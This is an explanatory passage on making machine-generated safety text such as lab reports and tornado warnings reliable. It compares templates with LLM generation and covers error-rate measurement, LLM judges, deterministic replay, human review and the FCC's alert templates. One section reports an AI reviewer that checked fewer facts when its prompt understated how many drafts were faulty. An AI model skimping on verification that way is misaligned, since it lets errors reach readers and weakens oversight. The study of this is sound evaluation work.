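The first rule blocks the urea value after "Potassium", and the third blocks the report that omits potassium. Checking these rules should be much easier than checking C code, because a program has to be safe for every possible input, while a lab record contains a few known values. Simple comparisons would be enough, without a solver that may run out of time.

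But "Potassium has fallen from 7.0 to 6.8 mmol/L" obeys all three rules, even though it could mislead a reader because the level is still critical. Unlike division by zero, "misleading" has no exact definition, so someone would have to think of this case in advance and add a rule, for example that "still critical" must follow any change in a critical result. The rules also work only for sentences that the grammar describes, so they cannot be applied to free generation. Even for C, Maghera and colleagues warn that people easily make mistakes when they write such rules by hand.

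### What software can verify

Every property in this table depends on a correct source record. The third column lists what else has to be right.

| Hybrid | Property that software can verify | What must be trusted | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks a template | The text is approved, its values come from the right fields and its condition holds | The templates, their conditions and the code that fills the slots | A poor choice between templates that both fit, or a template that leaves something out |
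| Placeholders | Each filled-in value matches the field that the model named | The field names and the code that fills them | Wrong field, false or misleading words, omissions |
| Tagged numbers | Each marked number matches the entry in its tag | The matching rule and the code that adds the mark | Wrong tag, numbers without a tag, false or misleading words, omissions |
| Quoting | Each quotation is word for word | The lookup, the current version of the document and a display that separates quotations from comments | Wrong passage, missing context, false comments, omissions |
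| Grammar listing names and numbers | No other names or numbers appear | The checker and the program that builds the grammar | Number on the wrong item, misleading comparison, omissions |
| Grammar listing whole facts, critical ones required | Every statement matches the record and no critical result is missing | The checker, the program that builds the grammar and the critical flags | Omission of other results, misleading order or emphasis |
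| Rephrase and check | The listed names, numbers and phrases are still there | The template text, the list and the comparison code | Changed meaning around the listed items |
| Rules about meaning | The text obeys every rule, if the solver gives an answer | The rules, the solver and the code that connects them | Anything that no rule covers |

### Guarantees and lower error rates

If a property in the second column rules out a severe error completely, it is a safety benefit that a team can verify. In the lab report, the two most severe errors are a wrong potassium value and a missing one. The stricter grammar rules out both, and anyone can confirm this by reading the five reports it allows. Template selection also rules out both if its conditions are correct and every template for a critical result includes the value. These benefits do not depend on how good the model is, so they remain when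 the model is replaced.

Placeholders fail this test. They guarantee that the software copies digits correctly, but the potassium sentence can still contain the urea value. To the doctor, that is the same error as a miscopied digit. Placeholders may make wrong values much rarer, but only measurement can show by how much. A grammar that lists only names and numbers has the same weakness.

Whether to use exact quotation depends on which errors would cause harm. Exact copying guarantees that no word is changed, which matters when one word could alter a drug dose or a contract clause, but it doesn't guarantee that no passage is left out. In the hospital test, the rate of major omissions rose from zero to 17 per cent with a different prompt, although both prompts asked for material straight from the guideline.

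Tagging numbers protects only readers who notice a missing mark and have time to look up the value. Marks and links can also make readers too confident in the rest of the text. Solatorio warns that users may take a mark on a number as proof that the whole statement is correct.

Rephrasing a template's approved text can only preserve its facts or damage them. The more natural wording may be easier to read and understand, but if a team cannot show this benefit, it should print the original.

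A system can combine these methods so that it is guaranteed not to make the severe errors. For the lab record, a rule can print the potassium result of 6.8 and the instruction to call a doctor. Below that, a model can select lines from the hospital's guideline on high potassium, and software can copy them. The model may still choose the wrong lines, but the doctor will already have seen the potassium result.

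## Measuring the error rates of the candidates

When a method can't rule out an error, the team has to measure how often it happens, because the comparison formula requires an error rate for each candidate. Published rates come from other people's records, so the team has to run its own test.

### Choosing the test cases

Every candidate should get the same inputs, or one may look better only because its cases were easier. Only the inputs on which one candidate fails and the other succeeds help decide between them. Suppose systems A and B each write a text for the same 1,000 inputs, and A alone fails on 10 while B alone fails on 3. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9 per cent of the time, so the team needs more cases before it can call B better.

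A random sample of past records will contain few rare cases, so the team should add more of them, along with malformed records, such as one with no end time or a date in the future. For many malformed records, the right output is a refusal, and any text counts as an error.

The team then has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is. Suppose 1 per cent of real records are unusual, but the test has 500 ordinary and 500 unusual ones. A candidate makes one error on the ordinary records and 25 on the unusual ones. The raw error rate is 2.6 per cent, but in service it would be about

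0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.25%

Missing outputs count as errors too. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026), some models used up their token limit on reasoning and wrote nothing for some tables. Leaving out such cases would hide a failure that is severe when the text is a tornado warning.

### Marking the errors

Span annotation shows what is wrong with a text, which a single score does not. A person marks the exact words that are wrong, assigns a category and may add a reason. Thomson and Reiter introduced a version of this for computer-written basketball reports in 2020. An annotator might mark errors in this invented text about the lab record: "Potassium has fallen to 6.7 mmol/L and the patient is comfortable. Sodium is normal."

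| Marked words | Category | Reason | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6.7" | Contradicts the record | The result is 6.8 | Ordinary |
| "has fallen" | Misleading | The level is still critical | Severe |
| "the patient is comfortable" | Cannot be checked | The record contains only lab results | Severe |
| None | Omission | The critical flag is missing | Severe |
| None | Omission | The urea result is missing | Ordinary |

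For the last two rows, annotators have no words to mark. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) warns that span annotation does not suit omissions. Annotators therefore also need the list of required statements from the requirements stage, and should tick off each one.

At least two people should mark errors in the same texts without seeing each other's work or knowing which system wrote them. Their agreement is commonly measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), three researchers marked 240 texts from four systems. Alpha was 0.90 for the average number of errors per system, 0.58 for the number in each text and 0.37 for the exact words marked. For misleading statements,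 it was close to zero both per text and per system.

Three experts could therefore rank the systems reliably, but they could not agree on what was misleading. A team can't drop the category, because misleading wording may be a severe error, and Reiter has argued since 2020 that most users of data-to-text systems will not accept it. Instead, the team can have the annotators discuss their disagreements and agree on a rule, such as "a fall in a critical result is misleading unless the text adds that it is still critical".

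Annotators also need to know the subject. Kasner and colleagues hired online workers who had passed a qualifying test, then reviewed 108 of their annotations. Only 49 were fully correct, and in 31 the workers had marked something that was not an error.

### Why similarity scores miss errors

Researchers have often avoided this work by measuring how closely a text resembles one a person wrote. BLEU, a well-known score of this kind, is based on sequences of one to four words. For each length, it calculates the share of the output's sequences that also appear in the reference text. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and lowers the result if the output is too short.

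Take the template's warning as the reference: "Tornado warning for central Walthall County until 6:45 a.m. Take shelter now." Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, two other texts score as follows:

| Text | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado warning for central Walthall County until 5:45 a.m. Take shelter now. | No | 0.73 |
| Take shelter now. A tornado warning is in force for central Walthall County until 6:45 a.m. | Yes | 0.49 |

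The first score is (11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9)^(1/4). One wrong digit makes the warning useless but changes only one of its twelve words, while a harmless reordering breaks up many word sequences.

### How many clean texts are enough

Suppose people check n texts and find no errors. If the true error rate is r and the texts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

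r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, people must therefore check about 30,000 texts without finding an error. If they do find errors, they need more:

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Texts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
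| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

Most published tests are far smaller. Experts found no unsupported facts in 100 texts from Lango and Dušek's program, but this shows only that the share of texts with such errors was probably below 3 per cent. Ive and colleagues' clinicians found no major omission in 96 hospital answers, which gives about the same upper limit for omissions.

The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only a share d, the limit rises to 3/(d·n), so checkers who miss half the errors would have to read 60,000 texts without finding an error, rather than 30,000. The texts must also resemble those the system will write in service. An error rate measured on 30,000 warnings from a quiet summer is weak evidence of the rate on a night with 13 bulletins in half an hour.

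Kasner and colleagues paid about $500 per 1,000 texts annotated, and each text took a little over two minutes. At that rate, annotating 30,000 texts would cost $15,000 and take nearly 1,100 hours. The annotators were right less than half the time, and experts would cost more.

A template system avoids most of this because people can read every branch. At 30 seconds a text, reading the 4,096 branches of the earlier example takes 34 hours, compared with 250 hours for 30,000 texts. Reading every branch also gives stronger evidence, because it covers the wording for every record that the rules accept. The team still needs a sample of real records to find faults in the source data and cases that no template fits. Free generation has no list of branches to read, so the team also has to rely on sampling for all its evidence about the wording.

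### Why an update restarts the count

The calculation assumes a single error rate, r. A new version of a model has different probabilities for every token, so it has its own r, and 30,000 clean texts from the old version put no upper bound on it. The new rate may be higher. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, did far worse in XML than its predecessor. A new prompt or temperature can also change the rate.

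If the supplier replaces the model twice a year, the team has 60,000 texts to check each year. After a change to a template, people need to read only the texts that changed. The same is true after a change of model, but a new model writing freely will rarely repeat the old one's wording exactly. If the model only picks one of three approved templates, most of its outputs will stay the same, and people need to check only the cases where its choice changed. A team that expects frequent updates therefore has a further reason to limit what the model does.

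### How far error rates have fallen

In 2019 Reiter was shocked that many researchers seemed not to care about factual mistakes in their systems' texts. Such mistakes were still very common when Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested open models with 7 billion parameters on five kinds of data. They found at least one error in 76 to 86 per cent of the texts.

The title of a 2025 paper suggests that larger models make this worse. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, actually found that inconsistency generally falls as models grow. "Exponentially" refers to the shape of the curve,

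inconsistency = C·e^(βx) + D

where x is the size of the model, and C, β and D are fitted to the data. Because β was negative, the curve drops quickly at first and levels off at D, at around 3 to 4 billion parameters. Inconsistency rose with size only on two datasets, about restaurants and video games, when the software chose likely tokens instead of sampling at random.

The levelling off is weak evidence about current systems. The models came from three old families, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, and had at most 13 billion parameters. Mahapatra and colleagues trained each one on the task and did not test prompting, which is how most people now use models. The evaluation also relied on four automatic measures, with no human checks.

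For newer models, the broadest results come from Song and colleagues, who used the same five kinds of data as Kasner and Dušek. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, wrote 100 texts of each kind from a prompt alone. The table shows the percentage of texts with at least one error, according to GPT-5.1:

| Input | Average length in tokens | Any error | Contradicts the data | Cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
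| Facts about a person, place or thing | 122 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Ice hockey game | 335 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 57 | 1 | 57 |
| Five-day weather data | 3,294 | 49 | 29 | 23 |
| Figures for a chart over time | 3,742 | 38 | 21 | 12 |

On average, 36 per cent of the texts had an error, less than half the rate for the 2024 models. The comparison is rough because the judges differed.

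The kind of error matters more than the average error rate. When the input was a list of separate facts, GPT-4.1 almost never contradicted it, even for phones with long specifications. Its errors were additions, many of which may be harmless. Under the judge's instructions, for example, calling an actor "popular" is an error if the data do not mention popularity. But with long series of numbers, between a fifth and a third of the texts contradicted the data. To summarise a series, a model has to find a maximum, an average or a trend, and it can get that wrong even if it copies every number correctly.

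These figures don't count omissions, which the judge was told to ignore, so they can make a system that writes less look more accurate. Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 40,000 examples of facts turned into sentences. The share of its hockey reports with an error fell from 47 to 2 per cent, but their average length fell from 75 tokens to 40.

To test summarising on its own, Eida and colleagues asked four open models to write 20 statements about each of 100 small tables, using words such as "all", "no" and "most". "Most people over 70 are retired" is true only if more than half of the people over 70 in the table are retired. Llama 3.1 8B never referred to anything outside the table, yet only 48.7 per cent of its statements were true. Two newer models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, did better, but up to 10 per cent of their statements were still false, even though the tables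 had only 15 rows. Software should therefore do the arithmetic before a model writes anything.

Models released since GPT-4.1 are much stronger and probably make fewer errors. But 36 per cent is far above a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even in the first row of the table, where 100 texts contained no contradictions, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

### What automatic checkers catch

A program can check exact values without error and with little compute, provided its input specifies where each value belongs. For statements that summarise several values, Eida and colleagues had a model write a short program for each statement without showing it the values in the table. They then ran the program on the table to get a verdict. For GPT-OSS 120B, the verdicts matched people's judgments 97.5 per cent of the time. This kind of check catches a false "most", but it does not catch misleading true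 statements or omissions.

A model judge, a language model that reads the text and the data and lists the errors, can look for any kind of problem. Kasner and colleagues paid $3.60 per 1,000 texts for OpenAI's o3-mini, less than a hundredth of the cost of human annotators. They reviewed annotations by six models and found 49.5 per cent fully correct, slightly more than for the online workers. The models often found a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and some marked harmless rounding as an error. They also misread data, for example by reporting that wind speeds were missing when the data included them. Detailed guidelines helped, while worked examples helped one model and hurt another.

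Judges that agree on a ranking can still disagree about the error rate. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same texts. Their average error counts for each system had a correlation of 0.955, but the percentages of texts with an error could be far apart:

| Texts | Judge | Any error | Contradicts the data | Cannot be checked | Style and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, facts about a person, place or thing | GPT-5.1 | 39 | 4 | 37 | 4 |
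| The same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 5 | 34 | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B, phone specifications | GPT-5.1 | 34 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
| The same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The judges nearly agreed about contradictions here but differed over what else counts as an error. On the chart data they also differed about contradictions, with one judge finding them in 48 per cent of Qwen3-32B's texts and another in 67 per cent. On two of the five kinds of data, GPT-5.1's counts of misleading statements for four systems correlated weakly and negatively with people's counts.

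Judges are also poor at finding the mistakes people make. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) describes test cases built from newspaper corrections, including some with wrong units. GPT-5.4 scored 52 per cent on a measure that combines the share of wrong words it found with the share of its flagged words that were wrong. A team comparing a model's texts with its staff's therefore can't rely on a judge to count the staff's errors.

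### Correcting for the judge's own errors

Suppose a judge flags a share d of faulty texts and a share a of good ones. If the true error rate is e, the share of texts that it flags is

p = e·d + (1 − e)·a

and solving for e gives

e = (p − a)/(d − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and adds a confidence interval. To estimate d and a, people have to label a separate sample of texts that the judge has also assessed. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), better prompts and extra training do not remove the judge's errors, so the correction is still necessary.

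The correction works well when errors are common but poorly when they are rare. Take the two error rates from the worked example of the comparison formula, 0.5 per cent for the model and 0.02 per cent for the template, and a judge that flags 90 per cent of faulty texts and 2 per cent of good ones:

| Candidate | True error rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5% | 2.44% |
| Template | 0.02% | 2.02% |

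A 25-fold difference has almost disappeared because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The formula recovers the true rates only if a is exactly right. If the team believed that a was 1.5 per cent, it would estimate the model's error rate at 1.1 per cent, about double the true figure. If it believed that a was 2.5 per cent, its estimate would be negative. To measure a to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 75,000 good texts, more than the 30,000 texts they would have to check without a judge.

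Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using for such an estimate. Suppose it is right about a share q of both good and faulty texts, and people can label a large sample. Using their labels to correct the judge then gives a more precise estimate than using them alone if the true error rate lies in the range

1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time can help measure only error rates between about 6 and 94 per cent, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time only those between 1 and 99 per cent. To help measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge would have to be right about 99.99 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore help to reject bad candidates early, but it can't show that a good one is safe.

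The judge can also help people find errors faster. If the model in the table wrote 30,000 texts, 150 would be faulty. The judge would flag 732 texts, and careful readers would find 135 of the faulty ones among them. The other 15 would be among the 29,268 texts that the judge passed, so people would have to read a random sample of those too.

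## Arranging review, records and a fallback

Even a system with a very low error rate will eventually send a harmful text, and someone will have to find out what happened. Suppose a ward receives a lab report that gives the potassium as 4.6 mmol/L, when the result was 6.8 and 4.6 was the urea. An auditor will want to know how the wrong number got there, whether it could happen again, who approved the wording, and what had changed since the last correct report.

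If a template wrote the report, the auditor can find the rule that printed the sentence and the field that filled the slot. If an edit the day before made the rule read the third row of the record instead of the second, the change history shows the edited line, who changed it and who approved it. If a model wrote text with placeholders, the auditor can see from the log that it chose [urea.today], but not why. If a model wrote freely, the auditor can see only that the record contained 6.8 and the text 4.6.

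### Three meanings of "auditable"

People use the word for three different properties:

- **Tracing** means finding the rule and the data value that produced a sentence.
- **Replay** means running the system again on the same input and getting the same text.
- **Prior approval** means that people have read every possible wording before the system goes into service.

| Method | Tracing | Replay | Prior approval |
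|---|---|---|---|
| Canned text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Templates and rules | Yes | Yes, with the old rules and record | Yes, if there are few enough branches to read |
| Model picks a template | The wording and values, but not the choice | Only with deterministic inference | Yes |
| Constrained decoding | The grammar rule that allowed a word, but not why the model picked it | Only with deterministic inference | Only if the grammar is very small |
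| Free generation | No | Only with deterministic inference | No |

Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same input always gives the same output. It provides only replay. An auditor who gets the same wrong "4.6" on every run knows that the error is repeatable but not why it happened. A rule-based system with thirty independent conditions provides both tracing and replay, but it has a billion branches, too many for anyone to read.

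An auditor can look for the cause of a model's error by changing the input, for example by removing the urea row and running the model again. If the error disappears, the row probably played a part. But there is no faulty line to correct, and changing the prompt to fix the error may change other texts too. If the auditor asks the model for its reasons, the answer is also generated text and may be wrong.

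Model versions are also harder to compare than template versions, which differ in a few visible lines. Two versions of a model may differ in every parameter, so the team can compare only their outputs. Some developers have to prove to a regulator that their texts are safe under all circumstances. Reiter, in *LLMs and Data-to-text*, calls this a major challenge for systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

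### What to log

To replay a template's text, a team needs the old rules and a copy of the source record. The copy matters because the source may change or disappear, as the withdrawn earthquake notices did. A model needs a longer log:

- the exact model version, including the numerical precision of its weights
- the serving software and the type of hardware
- the full prompt, with any retrieved passages in their original order
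- the temperature, the length limit and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws
- the source record as it stood at that moment
- the grammar and the version of the checker
- the model's raw output, every later edit, the reviewer's name and the text that went out.

The last item is the most important because an organisation that has kept the text it sent doesn't need a replay to establish what the reader saw.

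Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, built a log of this kind for financial tasks. The log also records which version of the document collection the model searched, so that an auditor can repeat a run months later even if the documents have changed. They ran five models 16 times under each set of conditions. At a temperature of 0, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 12.5 per cent of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better, but five models are too few to show that size is the cause. Other researchers have since got identical outputs from repeated runs of a 70-billion-parameter model.

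### Why the same input can give different outputs

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such additions. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is, even with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed.

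Usually the difference is too small to affect the text, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one comes first. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of 350 requests run alone and then under normal load. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens but had little in common after the first different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, always taking its most likely token, gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the server load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

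Reusing stored results can also change the output. To save time, servers keep intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests with 80 multi-step tasks, with requests sent one at a time to rule out batching effects. Without reuse, every repeated run matched exactly. When one model used stored results instead of recomputing them, 37 per cent of the tasks came out differently. With its weights compressed to four bits, the figure was 82.5 per cent. A log of the request alone is therefore not enough for replay, because the output also depends on what the server had stored.

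Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes meant to remove these differences. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes in four configurations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical token scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four showed differences, although a different score doesn't always change the text. Qin and colleagues then built a serving program with a partly machine-checked proof that batches and stored results cannot affect the scores. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

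Deterministic generation no longer has to be much slower than standard generation. In tests by Xin and colleagues, existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Gond and colleagues propose enforcing determinism only for requests that need it, such as audits. The slowdown is therefore a weak reason for an organisation that runs its own model to go without replay. A customer of a commercial model usually can't control the server and has to ask the supplier for replay.

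When exact replay fails, an auditor can still check whether the logged text plausibly came from the stated model. Karvonen and colleagues feed the prompt and the text into a trusted copy of the model and compare each token with the token that copy would pick with the same seed. More than 98 per cent of tokens match if the supplier ran the right model with the right settings. The method can detect compression to four bits within 300 tokens, but it requires access to the model's weights.

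### Does human review make free generation safe?

Many organisations plan to let a model write freely and have a person check every text. In the earlier example, the model made errors in 0.5 per cent of texts and the template in 0.02 per cent. To match the template's error rate, reviewers would have to catch 96 per cent of the model's errors.

Experiments with planted errors suggest that this is hard to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

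| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Comparing a potassium value with a record should be much easier than rating a mammogram, which takes judgment. But a long summary of a patient's notes is hard to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to check. Fluent wording may make this worse, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

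Studies of people editing drafts are small. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited a model's draft for others, and told the model what to change for the rest. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the doctors sometimes trusted them too readily. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing but introduced errors.

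*CARE* (2026) reports a test in which three clinicians looked for and corrected omissions in model-written summaries. Their edits reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, whether or not software had flagged likely omissions. The clinicians were co-authors and a model did the scoring, so the result is preliminary.

Omissions are hard for AI reviewers to catch too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Using several AI systems can therefore help a human reviewer, although Litvak did not count false alarms, which take time to dismiss.

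Reviewers also need enough time to check each fact. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had 25 faulty drafts to check under each of four limits:

| Facts it could look up | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

In another test, 30 per cent of the drafts were faulty. When the prompt gave the figure as 3 per cent, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer facts per draft. People may behave differently, but their time is also limited. The prompt counted each lookup as three minutes, but one person reviewing all 13 tornado bulletins from that January morning would have had just over two minutes for each bulletin.

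The prompt also set the loss from a missed error at ten hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking everything is worth the time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of drafts are faulty. If the loss were 1,000 hours, the threshold would be 0.045 per cent. Full checking is therefore easy to justify for high-stakes text, if there is time to do it.

Review has its own cost, too. After analysing 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a model's reply than writing one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). In the comparison formula, the model's cost per case becomes

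(1 − d)·m·s + v

where d is the share of errors that reviewers catch and v is the cost of a review. If reviewers catch half the errors in the earlier example, they save about 0.25 units per text. A review that costs more than this isn't worth doing.

Reviewers may also trust templated text too readily, as they have older software. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another study, faulty alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors. Someone who has approved 500 identical warnings may well miss a wrong county in the next.

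Templates depend less on the reviewer than free generation does. People have already approved the wording without a deadline, so only the values and the choice of template can be wrong, and the reviewer knows where to look. In a free draft, the reviewer has to consider that any word could be wrong and any fact could be missing. Review can make free generation safer, but the evidence does not support relying on it to prevent severe errors.

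A team can improve its chances of catching errors by having reviewers copy the critical values from the record before they see the draft, so that software can compare those values with the ones in the draft. It can also plant known errors in a few drafts and block those drafts from going out. The share of planted errors that reviewers find is an estimate of d.

### Routing each case

A system doesn't have to use one method for every case. It can send each one along the safest route available:

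1. **Check the record.** If a refusal rule rejects the data, send the case to a person and do not print the doubtful values.
2. **Test for coverage.** A case is covered if exactly one template's conditions hold, every slot has a valid value and the record contains no code or field that the rules do not recognise.
3. **If the case is covered, use the template.**
4. **If it is not, and a reviewer is available, have a model write a draft.** Use constrained decoding if a suitable grammar exists and free generation if not. Nothing goes out until the reviewer approves it.
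5. **If nobody approves a draft by the deadline, send the minimal safe text.** This is canned text that is safe to send even when details are missing.

The coverage test should consist of rules, because a model that decides whether a case fits can force it into the wrong template, and the auditor won't be able to trace the decision. The condition about unrecognised fields is there because a template may have valid values in every slot and still leave out something new and important.

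Suppose the agency adds a third threat level, and a warning with the new code arrives 17 minutes before it expires. The place and end time are valid, but the new code is not on the list, so the case is not covered. Software can lock the place and end time in a draft and let the model phrase the threat. If no forecaster approves the draft within two minutes, the system sends "Tornado danger in your area. Take shelter now." A forecaster can follow up with details.

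The lab's minimal text would be different, for example "A potassium result needs urgent attention. Call the laboratory now." If the software can't read the result, the text must not imply that it is normal. For a text that can wait, the safest minimum may be a notice that it will be late.

Human review also needs enough staff. If a system receives 1,000 cases a day and covers 90 per cent of them, the other 100 go to review, which takes a little over eight hours at five minutes each. If coverage falls to 80 per cent, the work doubles. Coverage is likely to fall during an unusual event, when reviewers are already busy, so the team should rehearse using the minimal text before then.

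### Monitoring after launch

| Signal | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| More refusals | A broken data feed, a new code or more unusual cases |
| More overrides, where staff replace the system's text or route | A missing template, outdated wording or a wrong rule |
| More corrections to drafts | Worse drafts or more careful reviewers |
| Fewer corrections | Better drafts or less careful reviewers |
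| Drift in slot values | A changed unit, a faulty instrument or a default value |
| More minimal texts | Too few reviewers, or deadlines that are too short |

Drift can reveal faults that range checks miss. For example, warnings might normally last between 20 and 50 minutes, but one morning they all last exactly 60. Each end time is within the limits, but together they suggest that the software is filling in a default.

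A raw count of corrections can mislead because an edit may be purely stylistic, or may add a new error or unsupported information, according to the instructions for classifying doctors' edits in *Actionable Feedback* (2026). It is better for reviewers to record the type of each error as they approve a text. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* provides a seven-category form for this. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors also rated the harm each error could do, from 0 to 5. They rated 356 of 7,545 notes (4.7 per cent). Software should pick the sample at random, since reviewers may choose the texts easiest to judge.

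The share of drafts that staff use is also informative. At a New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4 per cent of the replies a model drafted for patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Better prompts raised the share from 12 to 20 per cent. But the software drafted a reply to every message, and 80 per cent of messages received no reply, so much of the output only added to what staff had to read.

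Suppliers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and the fault went undetected for weeks. A team can catch such faults earlier by running the same test records every day. If inference is deterministic, any difference in the output is a sign that something has changed. Otherwise, the team has to look for a change in the error rate.

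Each signal needs a threshold and a named person who can switch the system to the minimal text. For a template, one confirmed wrong value may justify the switch, because the same rule could cause errors in every later text.

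## Weather warnings and emergency alerts

Generated text first went into regular use in weather offices. FoG generated marine forecasts for Canada's weather service in English and French, producing both from the same data rather than translating one into the other. SumTime-Mousam, a later rule-based system, generated wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. When Reiter and colleagues compared its forecasts with ones written by human forecasters, readers often preferred the software's wording. It was more consistent because the developers had removed phrases such as "by evening".

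People need to understand a weather warning the first time, whereas a confusing routine forecast does limited harm because another follows within hours. Warnings in the United States also have to reach about 26 million people with limited English, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weather Safety* (2026).

### The US templates for phone alerts

US authorities can send a Wireless Emergency Alert to every suitable phone in a danger area. At present these alerts are in English and sometimes Spanish. In *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023), the FCC required participating mobile carriers to support 13 more written languages, counting Spanish, as well as American Sign Language. It chose templates stored on the phone:

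1. The phone holds the templates before any emergency starts.
2. An official picks a type of alert and fills in the slots.
3. The alert carries a signal that tells the phone which template to open.
4. The phone shows the template in its owner's default language, followed by the same template in English.

The FCC's public safety bureau then wrote the templates, which appear in the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025). It chose 18 types of alert. Some were among the most common in 2022, and the others leave people very little time to act.

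| Reason for inclusion | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Common | Tornado and flash flood (a warning and an emergency version of each), hurricane, storm surge, extreme wind, severe thunderstorm, dust storm, snow squall, test |
| Urgent | Fire, tsunami, earthquake, boil water, avalanche, hazardous materials, 911 outage |

The languages besides English are Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Haitian Creole, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Counting English and the two Chinese scripts, each alert has 15 written versions. The total is 270 texts, few enough for people to read every one in advance.

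Each written template has up to four slots: the sending agency, the location, the time and an optional web address. The sign language versions are videos without slots, because carriers can't yet insert new signs into a video. A Deaf interpreter signs the fixed message, and the phone then shows the English template with the details.

The bureau adopted the templates in January 2025, but the carriers' 30 months to comply started only when the government's official journal published them that December. The carriers must comply from 12 June 2028, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2026). Industry groups had asked for up to 54 months. The FCC put the cost to carriers at no more than $42.4 million.

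With the values for Walthall County, the French tornado warning would open like this:

> NWS New Orleans : un AVIS DE TORNADE est en vigueur pour central Walthall County jusqu'à 6:45 a.m.

The rest is fixed advice about where to shelter. The template has no slot for the threat level, so it can't be used to state that a tornado is on the ground when radar has only indicated one. It also can't include a sighting when there is one. Only the separate template for a tornado emergency, the highest level of danger, does.

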